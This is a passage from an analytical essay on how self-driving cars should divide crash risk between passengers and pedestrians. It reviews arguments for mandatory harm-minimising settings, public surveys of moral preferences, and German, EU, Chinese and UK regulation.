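A mandatory harm-minimising setting makes a person safer only if she is a pedestrian more than about 34 per cent of the time. The average in the example is 60 per cent, because it has three pedestrians and two passengers, so most people may well gain. But someone who always travels by car is better off when all cars put passengers first. She isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, and the state can't truthfully tell her that the mandatory setting is in her interest. Someone who never rides in a car has no setting to choose and gains from the mandate.

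The break-even point depends on how much risk the rule adds for passengers. If the car could drive onto an empty pavement, the mandatory setting would add only 0.4 percentage points to each passenger's risk, and would benefit anyone who was a pedestrian more than about 2 per cent of the time. Self-interest can therefore justify requiring passengers to accept small risks for others, but it is a poor argument for a rule that makes their car hit a wall.

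Gogoll and Müller state their rule as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" Hübner and White point out that a footnote leaves open whether those people include pedestrians. Including pedestrians changes the rule and, for many drivers, whether they benefit from it.

### If dilemmas are rare

Suppose that only one person in a million faces Pan's dilemma each year. Each person is still safer with a selfish car, and everyone is still less safe when all have one, but the added risk of death is now 1 in 6 million a year. In a country of 300 million people, that would mean 50 more deaths a year. Each user would also gain so little from a selfish car that a modest insurance discount might persuade her to give it up.

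Ordinary driving raises the same conflict far more often. Each user gains slightly if her car leaves a cyclist less room, but loses when she is outside the car and other people's cars give her less room. Based on the percentages from Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulations, if every car counted everyone's risk instead of only its passengers', someone who faced equal risks inside and outside the car would roughly break even at worst and gain substantially at best. The case for a mandatory setting therefore doesn't depend on trolley problems being common, provided the setting also covers everyday driving.

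### Choosing without knowing your place

Gogoll and Müller's other argument is the one from equal chances of every position in an accident. Hübner and White point out that John Harsanyi had used similar reasoning to argue for utilitarianism. If a community has N positions and you have a 1 in N chance of each, then:

expected utility = (1/N × utility of position 1) + (1/N × utility of position 2) + …

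This equals the average utility of all the positions, so a self-interested person chooses the arrangement with the highest average. In a crash, that is the option with the fewest expected deaths.

Contissa and colleagues use the same test against Derek Leben's maximin rule. In their example, a car can stay on course, with a 90 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60 per cent chance of killing each of three passers-by. Under Leben's rule, the car swerves, because the highest individual risk is then 60 per cent rather than 90. But somebody with an equal chance of being any of the four people has a 22.5 per cent risk of death if the car stays on course and a 45 per cent risk if it swerves. They add that a person who dies gets no comfort from having faced a lower risk.

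Contissa and colleagues find maximin more plausible when the injuries are certain but differ in severity. Suppose the pedestrian would lose the use of both legs if the car stayed on course, and each of the passers-by would lose the use of one leg if it swerved. Some people would swerve for the sake of equality, though Contissa and colleagues call this very debatable.

Gogoll and Müller treat the assumption of equal chances as a claim about what people know, and it is false for the woman who drives everywhere. She can't predict her next accident, but she knows she will probably be in a car. Harsanyi instead treats the assumption as a condition of fairness, under which she should set that knowledge aside when she judges a rule for everybody. The objection doesn't refute his version, but he can no longer persuade her by appealing to her own interest. Hübner and White add that Harsanyi was distributing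 goods, and that it is harder to justify distributing deaths in this way.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin apply a stricter test when they defend the introduction of self-driving cars. They respond to Lin's worry that the cars might save 20,000 people a year but kill 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. In their view, a measure is in a person's interest if it lowers her risk when the decision is made, even if she is later unlucky. For example, gluing a windscreen into its frame makes a car safer, although it may occasionally delay a rescue and cause a death. But they add that introducing the cars could be a serious ethical problem if it raised the risk for an identifiable group. Hevelke (2016), in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, lists the same danger among the central issues for cars that minimise harm in crashes.

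Whether a mandatory setting passes this test depends on what it is compared with. The setting would expose habitual drivers to more risk than if all self-driving cars put passengers first, but probably to less than they face today, because self-driving cars would crash less often.

### What a mandate could do to sales

A mandatory setting could lead to more deaths if it discouraged people from buying self-driving cars. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan raised this possibility in a 2016 paper, which Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces with notes for students. A calculation with invented numbers shows how small a drop in sales would be enough to have this effect.

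Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars are 80 per cent safer than human drivers, and deaths fall in proportion to uptake:

deaths = 40,000 × (1 − uptake × 0.80)

At 60 per cent uptake, there are 20,800 deaths. Now suppose a utilitarian setting cuts the self-driving cars' own toll by a further 5 per cent, which makes them 81 per cent safer than human drivers:

| Setting | Uptake | Deaths a year |
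|---|---|---|
| Existing | 60% | 20,800 |
| Utilitarian | 60% | 20,560 |
| Utilitarian | 59.3% | 20,800 |
| Utilitarian | 50% | 23,800 |

The setting saves 240 lives a year if uptake doesn't change. The benefit disappears if uptake falls to 59.3 per cent, and at 50 per cent, 3,000 more people die each year. Raising uptake by one percentage point saves 320 lives a year even without the new setting, so a government that had to choose between improving the rule and slightly increasing uptake should increase uptake.

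This result depends on the cars being much safer than people. If they were only 20 per cent safer, a 5 per cent cut in their toll would make them 24 per cent safer, and uptake could fall from 60 to 50 per cent before the benefit disappeared. The result also depends on the assumed 5 per cent cut. The simulations don't provide a real figure for this, and it could be far lower if cars rarely have to choose whom to endanger.

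Savulescu and colleagues suggest that if people are less willing to buy a more ethical car, the state could offer them incentives to buy one or even compel them to. A subsidy that kept uptake at 60 per cent would save the 240 lives, but compelling people could increase the distrust that made them unwilling to buy.

### Robotaxis without a knob

A robotaxi's operator chooses its software, and the passenger neither buys the car nor sets its rule, so the argument for a personal setting largely disappears. The operator also can't claim that it acted to save its own life, because it isn't in the car. It could let each passenger choose a setting, but it would still have decided which options to include, and a child travelling alone could hardly be responsible for the result.

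The prisoner's dilemma moves from users to companies. If riders knew and cared how much weight each operator gave to passengers' safety relative to other people's, operators would compete to protect passengers. Riders who choose by price and waiting time would create no such pressure. An operator that pays the same compensation for a death inside its cars as outside also has a financial reason to minimise total deaths. If it paid less for one group, because its contracts limited passengers' claims or courts awarded pedestrians less, it would save money by giving that group less protection.

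Fleets also let a nervous rider try one journey without buying a car, and adoption depends on how many trips people take. But one company's decision, or one scandal, could affect thousands of cars at once. Regulators would have fewer decision-makers to deal with, and could require each operator to disclose its rule before licensing the fleet.

People who use robotaxis instead of owning a car may be pedestrians more often than habitual drivers are. If so, more of them would gain from a mandatory harm-minimising rule.

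### When the state should act

Kasap (2025), in *Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles*, argues that settings should be made mandatory before self-driving cars become widespread. Otherwise, cars that favour their passengers could gain a competitive advantage and become the market norm. Kasap's settings would prioritise minimising overall damage, avoid discriminating by sex, wealth, age, race and similar factors, and make life-and-death decisions explainable. Kasap would also reconsider the burden of proof, because people harmed under these settings may struggle to prove a claim.

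The adoption figures seem to favour delaying a mandate. If a mandate cut uptake from 60 to 50 per cent for a single year, 3,000 more people would die. The mandate would save 240 lives a year, so it would take more than 12 years to make up that loss. Each year of delay would lose only 240 lives.

But Kasap's timing could reduce the loss of sales. Once passenger-first cars are on the market, a mandate takes that priority away from their buyers. Before then, a buyer's main alternative is a human-driven car, which in the example causes five times as many deaths. A buyer who understood this would have little reason to refuse a self-driving car because of its crash rule. Many buyers may not see it that way, so an early mandate still risks losing some sales.

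Some people object to the state deciding at all. Bracanović, who would rather cars had no ethics settings, says that a mandatory setting takes moral decisions away from people when those decisions matter most, and that a majority vote wouldn't make it right. He quotes the German ethics commission's concern that the state would be acting paternalistically. But paternalism means restricting people for their own good, and a limit on how much a car may favour its passengers mainly protects other people. The objection is stronger against a rule that forbids someone travelling alone from taking extra risk to protect strangers.

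Nyholm suggests a compromise in which the state sets limits and users choose within them, for example by being more altruistic than the law requires. If Gogoll and Müller are right, most users would choose the most selfish setting allowed, so the state's limit would in effect be the rule for most cars. The state would also need to limit how altruistic a setting could be, because in Contissa and colleagues' altruistic mode, a car would sacrifice four passengers to save one pedestrian, even if only one of the four had chosen that setting.

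## Finding out what passengers and pedestrians will accept

A rule saves lives only if people use the cars that follow it. To find out which rules people would accept, researchers have asked them how a self-driving car should behave when a death is unavoidable, and whether they would buy a car that behaved that way.

### Six American surveys

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked 1,928 Americans such questions in six online studies, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. *Science* published a version of the paper in 2016. In these studies, a utilitarian car sacrifices its own passengers when that saves more people. The medians in the table are out of 100.

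| Study | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and more as the number rose |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a relative is riding with you? | Median 50 for a self-protective car, 19 for a utilitarian one |
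| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among different kinds of car? | A car that sacrifices its passenger for ten people got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below the midpoint in every version |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car if the government regulated its rule? | Median likelihood 59 without regulation, 21 with it |

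Participants in the first study also rated how carmakers should program the cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median rating was 85, but only 67 per cent of participants expected carmakers to program them to minimise casualties. In the second study, support for sacrificing the passenger became strong once doing so saved five or more pedestrians.

Imagining a relative in the car lowered moral approval in the third study, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint. Far fewer people wanted to own such a car. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, with the same form as the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller describe. A law could in principle solve it, but few participants wanted one. Participants agreed more readily to a law that binds software than to one that binds human drivers, yet even when the software would save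 ten people, average agreement was only about 40 out of 100.

The ratings are a poor guide to actual sales, so a fall from 59 to 21 doesn't mean that two-thirds fewer people would buy the car. Participants had just read about a crash in which the rule would kill them, and most people don't choose a car that way. Even the self-protective car scored only 50 after a story of that kind. But even a much smaller effect on sales could matter. In the adoption example, a fall in uptake of less than one percentage point cancelled the benefit of a utilitarian setting.

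The participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earned 25 cents each and did not necessarily represent the American public. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinions measured "at the very beginning of a new public issue" might not persist. In 2015 almost everyone had to imagine a self-driving car, but people in cities with robotaxis can now judge from experience.

### Passengers, pedestrians and onlookers

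In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021), Mayer, Bell and Buchner randomly assigned German participants to the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer. Each participant saw sketches of a car that couldn't stop and had to hit either an obstacle, killing whoever was inside, or the people on the road. In two experiments, 690 people weighed one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians. In two more, 700 people weighed one pedestrian against the same numbers of passengers.

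People in the passenger role were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the pedestrian role were the most willing. But most people in every role would sacrifice one passenger to save a group of pedestrians, and most of those in the pedestrian role would give up their own lives to save several passengers. Observers sided with the pedestrian when the choice was between one passenger and one pedestrian, and otherwise with the larger group.

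Participants might have been pretending to be noble, so Mayer and colleagues tested this on another 1,380 people. All of them imagined being a lone pedestrian facing a car with five passengers. When the researchers asked one group directly, 41.0 per cent said the car should kill the five to save them. The others saw that statement next to a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and said only whether they agreed with both or neither, or with exactly one. Nobody could tell from this what any individual thought about the car. But about 15.8 per cent of Germans have birthdays in those two months, so if a share s of people would save themselves:

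share answering "both or neither" = 0.158s + 0.842(1 − s)

If s is 40 per cent, for example, 57 per cent will answer "both or neither", so the researchers can calculate s from the share who give that answer. Their estimate was 40.1 per cent, almost the same as when they asked directly. People therefore seem to have answered the direct question honestly, although that doesn't show what they would do in front of a real car.

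People's viewpoint may affect their judgements of self-driving cars less than their judgements of human drivers. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* reports one comparison of pedestrians with car occupants in which the assigned viewpoint changed people's judgements of human drivers but made little difference for self-driving cars.

### What the car does if nobody intervenes

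Only 23 per cent of participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' American study approved of sacrificing one passenger to save one pedestrian, but most participants in Mayer and colleagues' German study did. One possible reason is that the car in the American study had to leave its course to kill its passenger. In the German study's sketches, the obstacle and the pedestrian were both on the road ahead, so neither crash was obviously the default.

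In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes about a rock that falls in front of a car. By default, the car hits the rock and its passengers die. If it swerves, it kills pedestrians who are lawfully using a crossing. In 78 per cent of choices, people had the car carry on. The figure fell to 61 per cent when the pedestrians were jaywalking and rose to 89 per cent when they were children.

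The average respondent would have the car swerve into a lone pedestrian only if the car carried about four or more passengers, and required about one more passenger for each additional pedestrian. No single weight on passengers relative to pedestrians reproduces this pattern. To match it, a programmer would have to count everyone equally and add a fixed penalty, equal to between two and three lives, for swerving into anyone.

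This resembles threshold deontology, the view that a rule against harming people holds until enough lives depend on breaking it. It is also a softer version of Hübner and White's protection for uninvolved people. But respondents may have been protecting pedestrians in particular, or they may have disliked swerving, and both motives lead to the same choice in this scene. Only 20 per cent of respondents always chose to save the larger number.

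### Britain, Japan and the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected almost 40 million decisions about unavoidable crashes from people in more than 200 countries. One of their strongest preferences was to save more lives, and they showed some preference for pedestrians over passengers. People in a cluster of Western countries cared more about the number of lives saved, while people in an Eastern cluster that included Japan cared more about sparing pedestrians.

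The format may have exaggerated support for counting lives. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) cites a follow-up study in which about 40 per cent of people chose to treat the two groups equally when researchers offered that option.

Takaguchi and colleagues surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan about cars that would save the most lives, save their occupants or save pedestrians. When asked which program all cars should have, 55 per cent of the British chose saving the most lives, and 55 per cent of the Japanese chose saving pedestrians. Their own purchases depended heavily on whom they had in mind:

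| Car people would buy | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Saves occupants, no mention of family | 23% | 16% |
| Saves occupants, young relative often a passenger | 57% | 40% |
| Saves pedestrians, no mention of family | 23% | 57% |
| Saves pedestrians, young relative often on foot | 50% | 74% |

Many people have relatives who do both, so neither family question gives their settled view.

Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting users choose their own setting would lead to the highest uptake, but they never asked how likely people were to buy a car with a personal setting. At the start of their survey, 74 per cent of the British and 82 per cent of the Japanese said they would probably buy a self-driving car. This fell to 47 per cent of the British if every car had to save its occupants, and to 60 per cent of the Japanese if every car had to save pedestrians. Because the researchers asked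 the opening question before mentioning programs for deciding who dies, some of the fall may come from thinking about such crashes rather than from losing a choice.

Their other answers allow a fairer comparison. About 77 per cent of the British and 79 per cent of the Japanese would probably buy a car under at least one of the three mandatory rules. Personal settings could therefore attract many buyers who would be put off if one rule applied to every car. But these people were imagining roads on which every car followed the same rule. With personal settings, a buyer could choose the rule for her own car but not for the cars around her.

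The researchers also estimated how much people would pay for a rule by having them choose between cars priced at £15,000, £19,000 and £23,000. British participants disliked a switch from saving the most lives to saving pedestrians as much as a £10,700 price rise, while Japanese participants liked it as much as a £4,180 price cut. The British figure is an extrapolation, because it exceeds the £8,000 difference between the cheapest and most expensive cars in the test.

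### A passenger-first rule under another name

Sui's Chinese survey shows how much the description of a rule can affect support for it. The 460 participants considered a car with failed brakes, one passenger and five pedestrians ahead. They said whether they would design a car to follow each of four rules, and whether they would buy it:

| Rule | Would design it | Would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: sacrifice the few to save the many | 55.7% | 44.1% |
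| Rawlsian: minimise the highest risk of death | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| Egoistic: protect the car's owner | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| Hybrid: a combination of the egoistic and utilitarian rules | 83.9% | 77.4% |

The hybrid rule protects the passenger in any conflict with pedestrians and saves the larger number only when the choice is between different pedestrians. If the car's owner is in conflict with five people on the road, it therefore does the same thing as the egoistic rule, yet more than twice as many people would design a car to follow the hybrid rule.

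Some participants may have liked the hybrid because it gave them an answer for the pedestrian-only case. Others may have taken it for a compromise between passengers and pedestrians. Sui also showed the rules in the same order every time, with the hybrid last, after participants had seen the drawbacks of the other three. A carmaker could cite this survey as support for a balanced rule and then sell a car that always puts its passengers first.

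### Imagining both places

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, argue that the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy comes partly from how researchers ask the question. Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to imagine being in the car but not to imagine being a pedestrian as well, even though car buyers are also pedestrians.

In their own experiments, Martin and colleagues told participants that they had an even chance of being a passenger or a pedestrian. The gap between participants' moral judgments and their willingness to buy or ride in the car disappeared. They judged the utilitarian car more moral and were also more willing to buy and ride in it.

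Giving people an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian removes any selfish reason for preferring one car. With one passenger and ten pedestrians, they have a 50 per cent chance of dying whichever side the car sacrifices. Under Harsanyi's test, they have an equal chance of being any of the 11 people, so their risk would be 9 per cent if the passenger dies and 91 per cent if the pedestrians do. Martin and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment that used such unequal odds and told people to answer selfishly, because its participants may have been avoiding risk for themselves instead of showing concern for others.

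The review doesn't report how large the effects were. A real buyer might not consider both the passenger's and the pedestrian's position, though an advertisement or a driving test could prompt her to.

### At the wheel in virtual reality

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had 189 people drive a simulated car towards figures standing in two lanes. When one lane held one adult and the other two, four or six, at most 12 of the 189 drove into the larger group.

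The researchers then put the single adult on a pavement. Lawlor expected most people to find a swerve onto the pavement clearly worse than a swerve on the road, but the location made little difference. Most drivers still hit the one person on the pavement to spare a larger group in the street. In the best-fitting model, drivers switched to the pavement when there were three people in the street instead of two.

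In the last part, drivers could spare a group only by going off a cliff. About half did so even for the smallest groups. Across all drivers, the best-fitting switching point was between four and five people. A planner that gave the passenger a weight between 4 and 5 would switch at the same point.

The virtual cliff was no danger to anyone, so the experiment probably overstates people's willingness to die. Some participants also said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill, and one drove into the group for that reason, expecting only to injure people. Participants were deciding while driving, whereas a person who sets a rule decides long before any crash.

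### Small risks instead of certain deaths

Most of these studies used scenarios in which somebody was certain to die. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* acknowledges that such dilemmas greatly exaggerate the moral decisions cars will face in everyday use.

In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), De Melo, Marsella and Gratch asked American participants to program a car to hit either a tunnel wall, endangering its driver, or five pedestrians. The collision carried a 10 to 90 per cent chance of serious injury or death, rather than certain death. Participants chose the wall more often when the driver's risk was low or the pedestrians' risk was high.

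In one experiment, 111 people could set the level of pedestrian risk above which the car should hit the wall. On average, this level rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it. If the driver faced a 50 per cent risk, for example, people wanted the car to hit the wall before each pedestrian's risk reached 50 per cent. With one driver and five pedestrians, that implies a passenger weight below 5. A strict utilitarian would choose the wall once each pedestrian's risk exceeded 10 per cent.

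De Melo and colleagues also told 200 people how other participants had supposedly chosen. People picked the wall more often if they believed others did, but many still picked it when they believed most others were selfish. This is evidence against Gogoll and Müller's prediction that exploited people will switch to selfish settings, but it is weak because the other drivers were a computer script and participants lost nothing by choosing generously.

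Krügel and Uhl tested a situation closer to ordinary driving. They showed 1,807 Germans a self-driving car between two other road users and let them slide it left or right. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone in both vehicles. People moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, even though this made a collision more likely overall. With five people on one side and one on the other, the car's fitted position was about 61, where 50 is the middle and higher numbers are farther from the fuller vehicle.

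When participants imagined being in the self-driving car themselves, the figure was about 58, and the difference was not statistically significant. They accepted a slightly higher risk of their own death to protect a larger group. In a follow-up test, 92 per cent knew that the middle was safest for them, so few can have taken that risk by mistake. Krügel and Uhl still want to repeat the experiment with money at stake, in case people didn't really identify with the passenger.

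Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the research to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found strikingly similar preferences across them. Countries may therefore disagree less about everyday risks than is suggested by the Moral Machine, which asked people about crashes where someone was certain to die. Answers about everyday risks are also more useful to programmers, because a car positions itself between other road users on every journey.

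### A preference for predictable cars

When people are unsure what will happen, many want the car to stay in its lane and brake. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, ran two experiments with 1,638 people. In the first, a car could stay in its lane or swerve, and either action might hit somebody. Participants' choices varied considerably with the probabilities when they knew them, and varied less when they didn't. People regarded an emergency stop in the lane as a reasonable default even when it did not minimise the expected loss. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) adds that more participants chose "never swerve" for self-driving cars than for human drivers.

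In the second experiment, participants judged a car that had already hit somebody. Knowing the outcome changed their opinion of the car less if it had stayed in its lane than if it had swerved. A manufacturer that fears public anger after a crash therefore has a reason to prefer braking even if it causes more deaths. In the three-option example, braking causes about three times as many expected deaths as steering onto the pavement. People who learned those figures might no longer defend braking.

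Saarinen (2024), in *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, asked people to defend their answers and found a stronger preference for rules. After five interviews and a group discussion in Finland, participants favoured a car that follows rules fixed in advance over one that calculates the best outcome. They wanted the car to confine harm to whoever was responsible, by default its user, and they strongly opposed choosing between people by age. Saarinen suggests that people may support choices based on age only when they don't have to justify them. The thesis had too few participants to show what the public thinks, but a larger study could test its findings.

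### Should public opinion set the rule?

A survey can help a government predict whether people will buy the cars and regard a rule as legitimate, but it cannot show that the rule is right. Suppose that, in the version of the three-option example where cars may not use the pavement, 60 per cent of residents are always passengers and 40 per cent are always pedestrians. If everyone votes selfishly, the passenger-first rule wins, even though the average risk of death in such an emergency is 8.1 per cent under that rule and 6.4 per cent under the one that loses.

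Krügel and Uhl give public judgement a larger role. On one view of risk, people may endanger others only if those others have agreed to it. They suggest that software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could count as a form of collective agreement. They also think that people judge better before an emergency than during one, and that a self-driving car can act on the earlier judgement. But a majority can agree to a rule without the consent of everyone it puts at risk, such as a bystander who opposed it.

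*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* quotes other researchers who think that an ethical system for the cars "should be based on human decisions made in the same context". But human decisions on the road include speeding and drunk driving. *What should AI see?* (2022) repeats a related criticism of the Moral Machine, which asked people to choose between athletes and overweight people, and between executives and homeless people. The answers may reveal something about the respondents and their cultures, but merely sorting potential victims in this way could violate basic human rights.

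Somebody also has to turn thousands of answers into one rule. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried this with the answers of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 of their Moral Machine dilemmas. They counted how often each person's choices fitted each of six moral principles, then gave each principle a share of the 100 seats in an imaginary parliament, which voted on what the car should do.

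Three of the six principles were versions of utilitarianism: save the most lives of any species, save the most human lives, or save the most years of human life. If all six fitted the answers equally well, these three would hold 50 seats. If the researchers had included only one version, utilitarianism would have held 25, even with the same public opinion. Kuilman and colleagues conclude that the results depend heavily on how researchers formulate the principles, and they advise caution.

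*Goodness behind a wheel* describes proposals to combine ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement. In the three-option example, engineers could explain that steering onto the pavement lowers expected deaths but endangers the bystander, and say how uncertain the estimates are. Members of the public, in the roles of passenger, pedestrian and bystander, could then say whether they would accept this and why. Regulators would learn which people object and for what reasons, which they cannot learn from the percentage of people who favour "utilitarian" cars.

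## Checking the rule against the law

A rule that most people accept may still be illegal. German and European Union law restricts what a self-driving car may do when every option endangers someone's life. Other lawmakers have mostly compared the car with a careful human driver, but that comparison gives less guidance on how the car should divide risk between people.

### Germany's ethics commission

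In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, headed by a former constitutional judge. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They published 20 rules in their *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report* (2017). Rule 9 deals with unavoidable accidents and makes four points:

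- The car may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The ban on offsetting is hard to reconcile with the permission to reduce injuries, and the members did not fully manage it. They compared crash software to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people who cannot be identified beforehand. By the same reasoning, they thought makers could program cars to minimise the number of victims if this reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". They still refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. They said the answer might be different if several people were already in immediate danger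 and the only question was how many to save, but they could not agree on this and asked for more research.

Few rules would pass the equal-measure test. In the three-option example with the pavement barred, a car that minimises deaths is much safer for pedestrians than a passenger-first car, but more dangerous for its passengers. A test that compared self-driving cars with today's human drivers would be easier to pass, because safer cars could lower the risk to both groups, though probably not by the same amount.

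The Ethics Commission also held that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others, so protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. But the user may not sacrifice uninvolved people. A passenger-first car therefore may not drive onto a pavement with people on it to save its passengers, and an act-utilitarian car may not do so to save three pedestrians.

### What the German statute left out

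Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 requires every self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming something, the system must give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, points out that the legislature adopted only part of Rule 9. The Act neither bans offsetting victims nor requires cars to save the larger number. A 2022 decree added what lawyers call the "Mercedes rule", in response to Christoph von Hugo's remark about saving the people in the car. If a car can protect its passengers' lives only by endangering other people's, it may not prioritize its passengers' protection over theirs. A passenger weight above 1 is therefore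 illegal in such an emergency, but a weight below 1 is not, because the decree protects only the people outside the car.

Applied to the three-option example, the commission's rules and the binding law give different answers:

| Option | Ethics commission's rules | 2021 Act and 2022 decree |
|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | Allowed | Allowed, unless the car brakes because it ranks its passengers above the pedestrians |
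| B. Steer into the wall | Unclear, because passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves but face only a 10% risk | Allowed |
| C. Steer onto the pavement | Forbidden, because the bystander is uninvolved | Not expressly forbidden, and has the fewest expected deaths |

A maker that chose option C because the Act requires it to reduce harm would still have to consider whether the constitution allows that choice. According to Kirchmair, most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on trading some lives for others. In the leading case, a 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act, the Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice the innocent people aboard a hijacked plane to save others.

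The ban on using personal characteristics clearly rules out a planner that counts the years of life each person stands to lose. It is less clear whether a planner may use someone's age to predict how badly a collision would injure them, since this estimates harm rather than judging the person's worth.

### Certain deaths and shifted risks

Kirchmair thinks the hijacked plane is a misleading comparison. Shooting it down is certain to kill everyone aboard, whereas a car that swerves usually only changes people's chances of survival. In the three-option example, the bystander has an 85 per cent chance of surviving option C.

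The European Court of Human Rights has treated that difference as important. In the Finogenov case, Russian forces had pumped gas into a Moscow theatre to overpower terrorists holding hostages. The court found that the use of gas did not in itself violate the hostages' right to life, partly because they had a real chance of surviving it. The gas was also meant to save the people it endangered, as Kirchmair concedes, whereas the bystander on the pavement gains nothing from the swerve.

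Kirchmair concludes that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, neither requires nor forbids software that saves the larger number. Kirchmair thinks states' duty to protect life may favour saving the larger group, even when the smaller group is almost certain to die. Any choice needs a justification, including the choice to leave the decision to carmakers. The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on such software. Some lawyers outside Germany also reject software that saves the larger number. Iris Eisenberger in Austria, for example, argues that an algorithm designed to kill the smallest number would violate human dignity.

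Option C would be legal if the law forbade only actions that are certain to kill, but a car could hardly drive past a pavement if the law forbade adding any risk to an uninvolved person. German law sets no numerical limit on risk between these extremes. Kirchmair argues that lawmakers will have to put numbers into the law because software needs more precise instructions than people do.

### The European Union

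An expert group appointed by the European Commission (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues) reported on the ethics of self-driving cars in 2020. According to Kirchmair's summary, the group thought a car might struggle to switch from its ordinary way of reducing risk to a special program for dilemmas. The group declined to prescribe a solution for every dilemma and recommended involving the public.

Two years later, the European Commission (2022) issued technical rules that fully automated vehicles must meet before they can be sold. The rules ban weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. They also adopt the idea behind the Mercedes rule, so a maker may not put the lives of people inside the car ahead of those outside. The car's strategy for avoiding or softening collisions should account for how vulnerable each road user is.

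These rules exclude strict passenger priority and any passenger weight above 1, at least in emergencies. They may also exclude a car that always brakes in its lane, because the car must be able to brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. A car that hit three pedestrians when the next lane was empty would probably fail that requirement, so the empty-space rule fits the text better.

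The rules tell the car to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users, but they don't settle whether it may steer towards one person to save five. Kirchmair thinks the wording could support either reading. The rules also list the ban on putting occupants' safety above that of people outside the car among the requirements for critical situations, so a maker could argue that the ban doesn't apply when a car leaves a cyclist slightly less room in order to stay farther from a lorry.

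Inspectors would find the ban hard to enforce by watching a single emergency, because a car that gives its passengers an illegal weight often makes the same choice as one that gives them a legal weight. A car that braked in the three-option example might be favouring its passengers or following Lawlor's rule against endangering anyone by swerving. An inspector would need another scene, in which the pavement was the safest place for the passengers, to tell the two apart.

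### China

China's Ministry of Science and Technology released ethics guidelines for driving automation on 23 July 2025, through a subcommittee of the national committee on technology ethics (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*, 2025). *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025) reports that the guidelines give priority to protecting human life inside and outside the vehicle. When an accident is unavoidable, the system should actively look for ways to minimise harm. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, put this more strongly, saying that harm to humans "should be minimized to the greatest extent" (Wang, *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, 2025).

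This wording is closer to the act-utilitarian rule than anything in German or EU law, and it counts against giving passengers strict priority. But a guideline to protect everyone and minimise harm doesn't settle what a car should do when those aims conflict. In the three-option example, minimising harm would mean choosing the pavement, but protecting people outside the car could also mean protecting the bystander. In China, guidelines also have less force than laws.

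China is now adding binding rules. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists a mandatory national standard, issued on 30 July 2026, that takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard covers cars that drive themselves under set conditions, including those that still need a human ready to take over, and requires them to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, would also require each new model to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules. A car that mounted the pavement to save lives might then follow the ethics guidelines on minimising harm while breaking a traffic rule.

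### The United Kingdom and the United Nations

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer overall. Ministers must have particular regard to the statement when they decide whether a car can drive itself safely and legally, and must report every year on how the cars perform.

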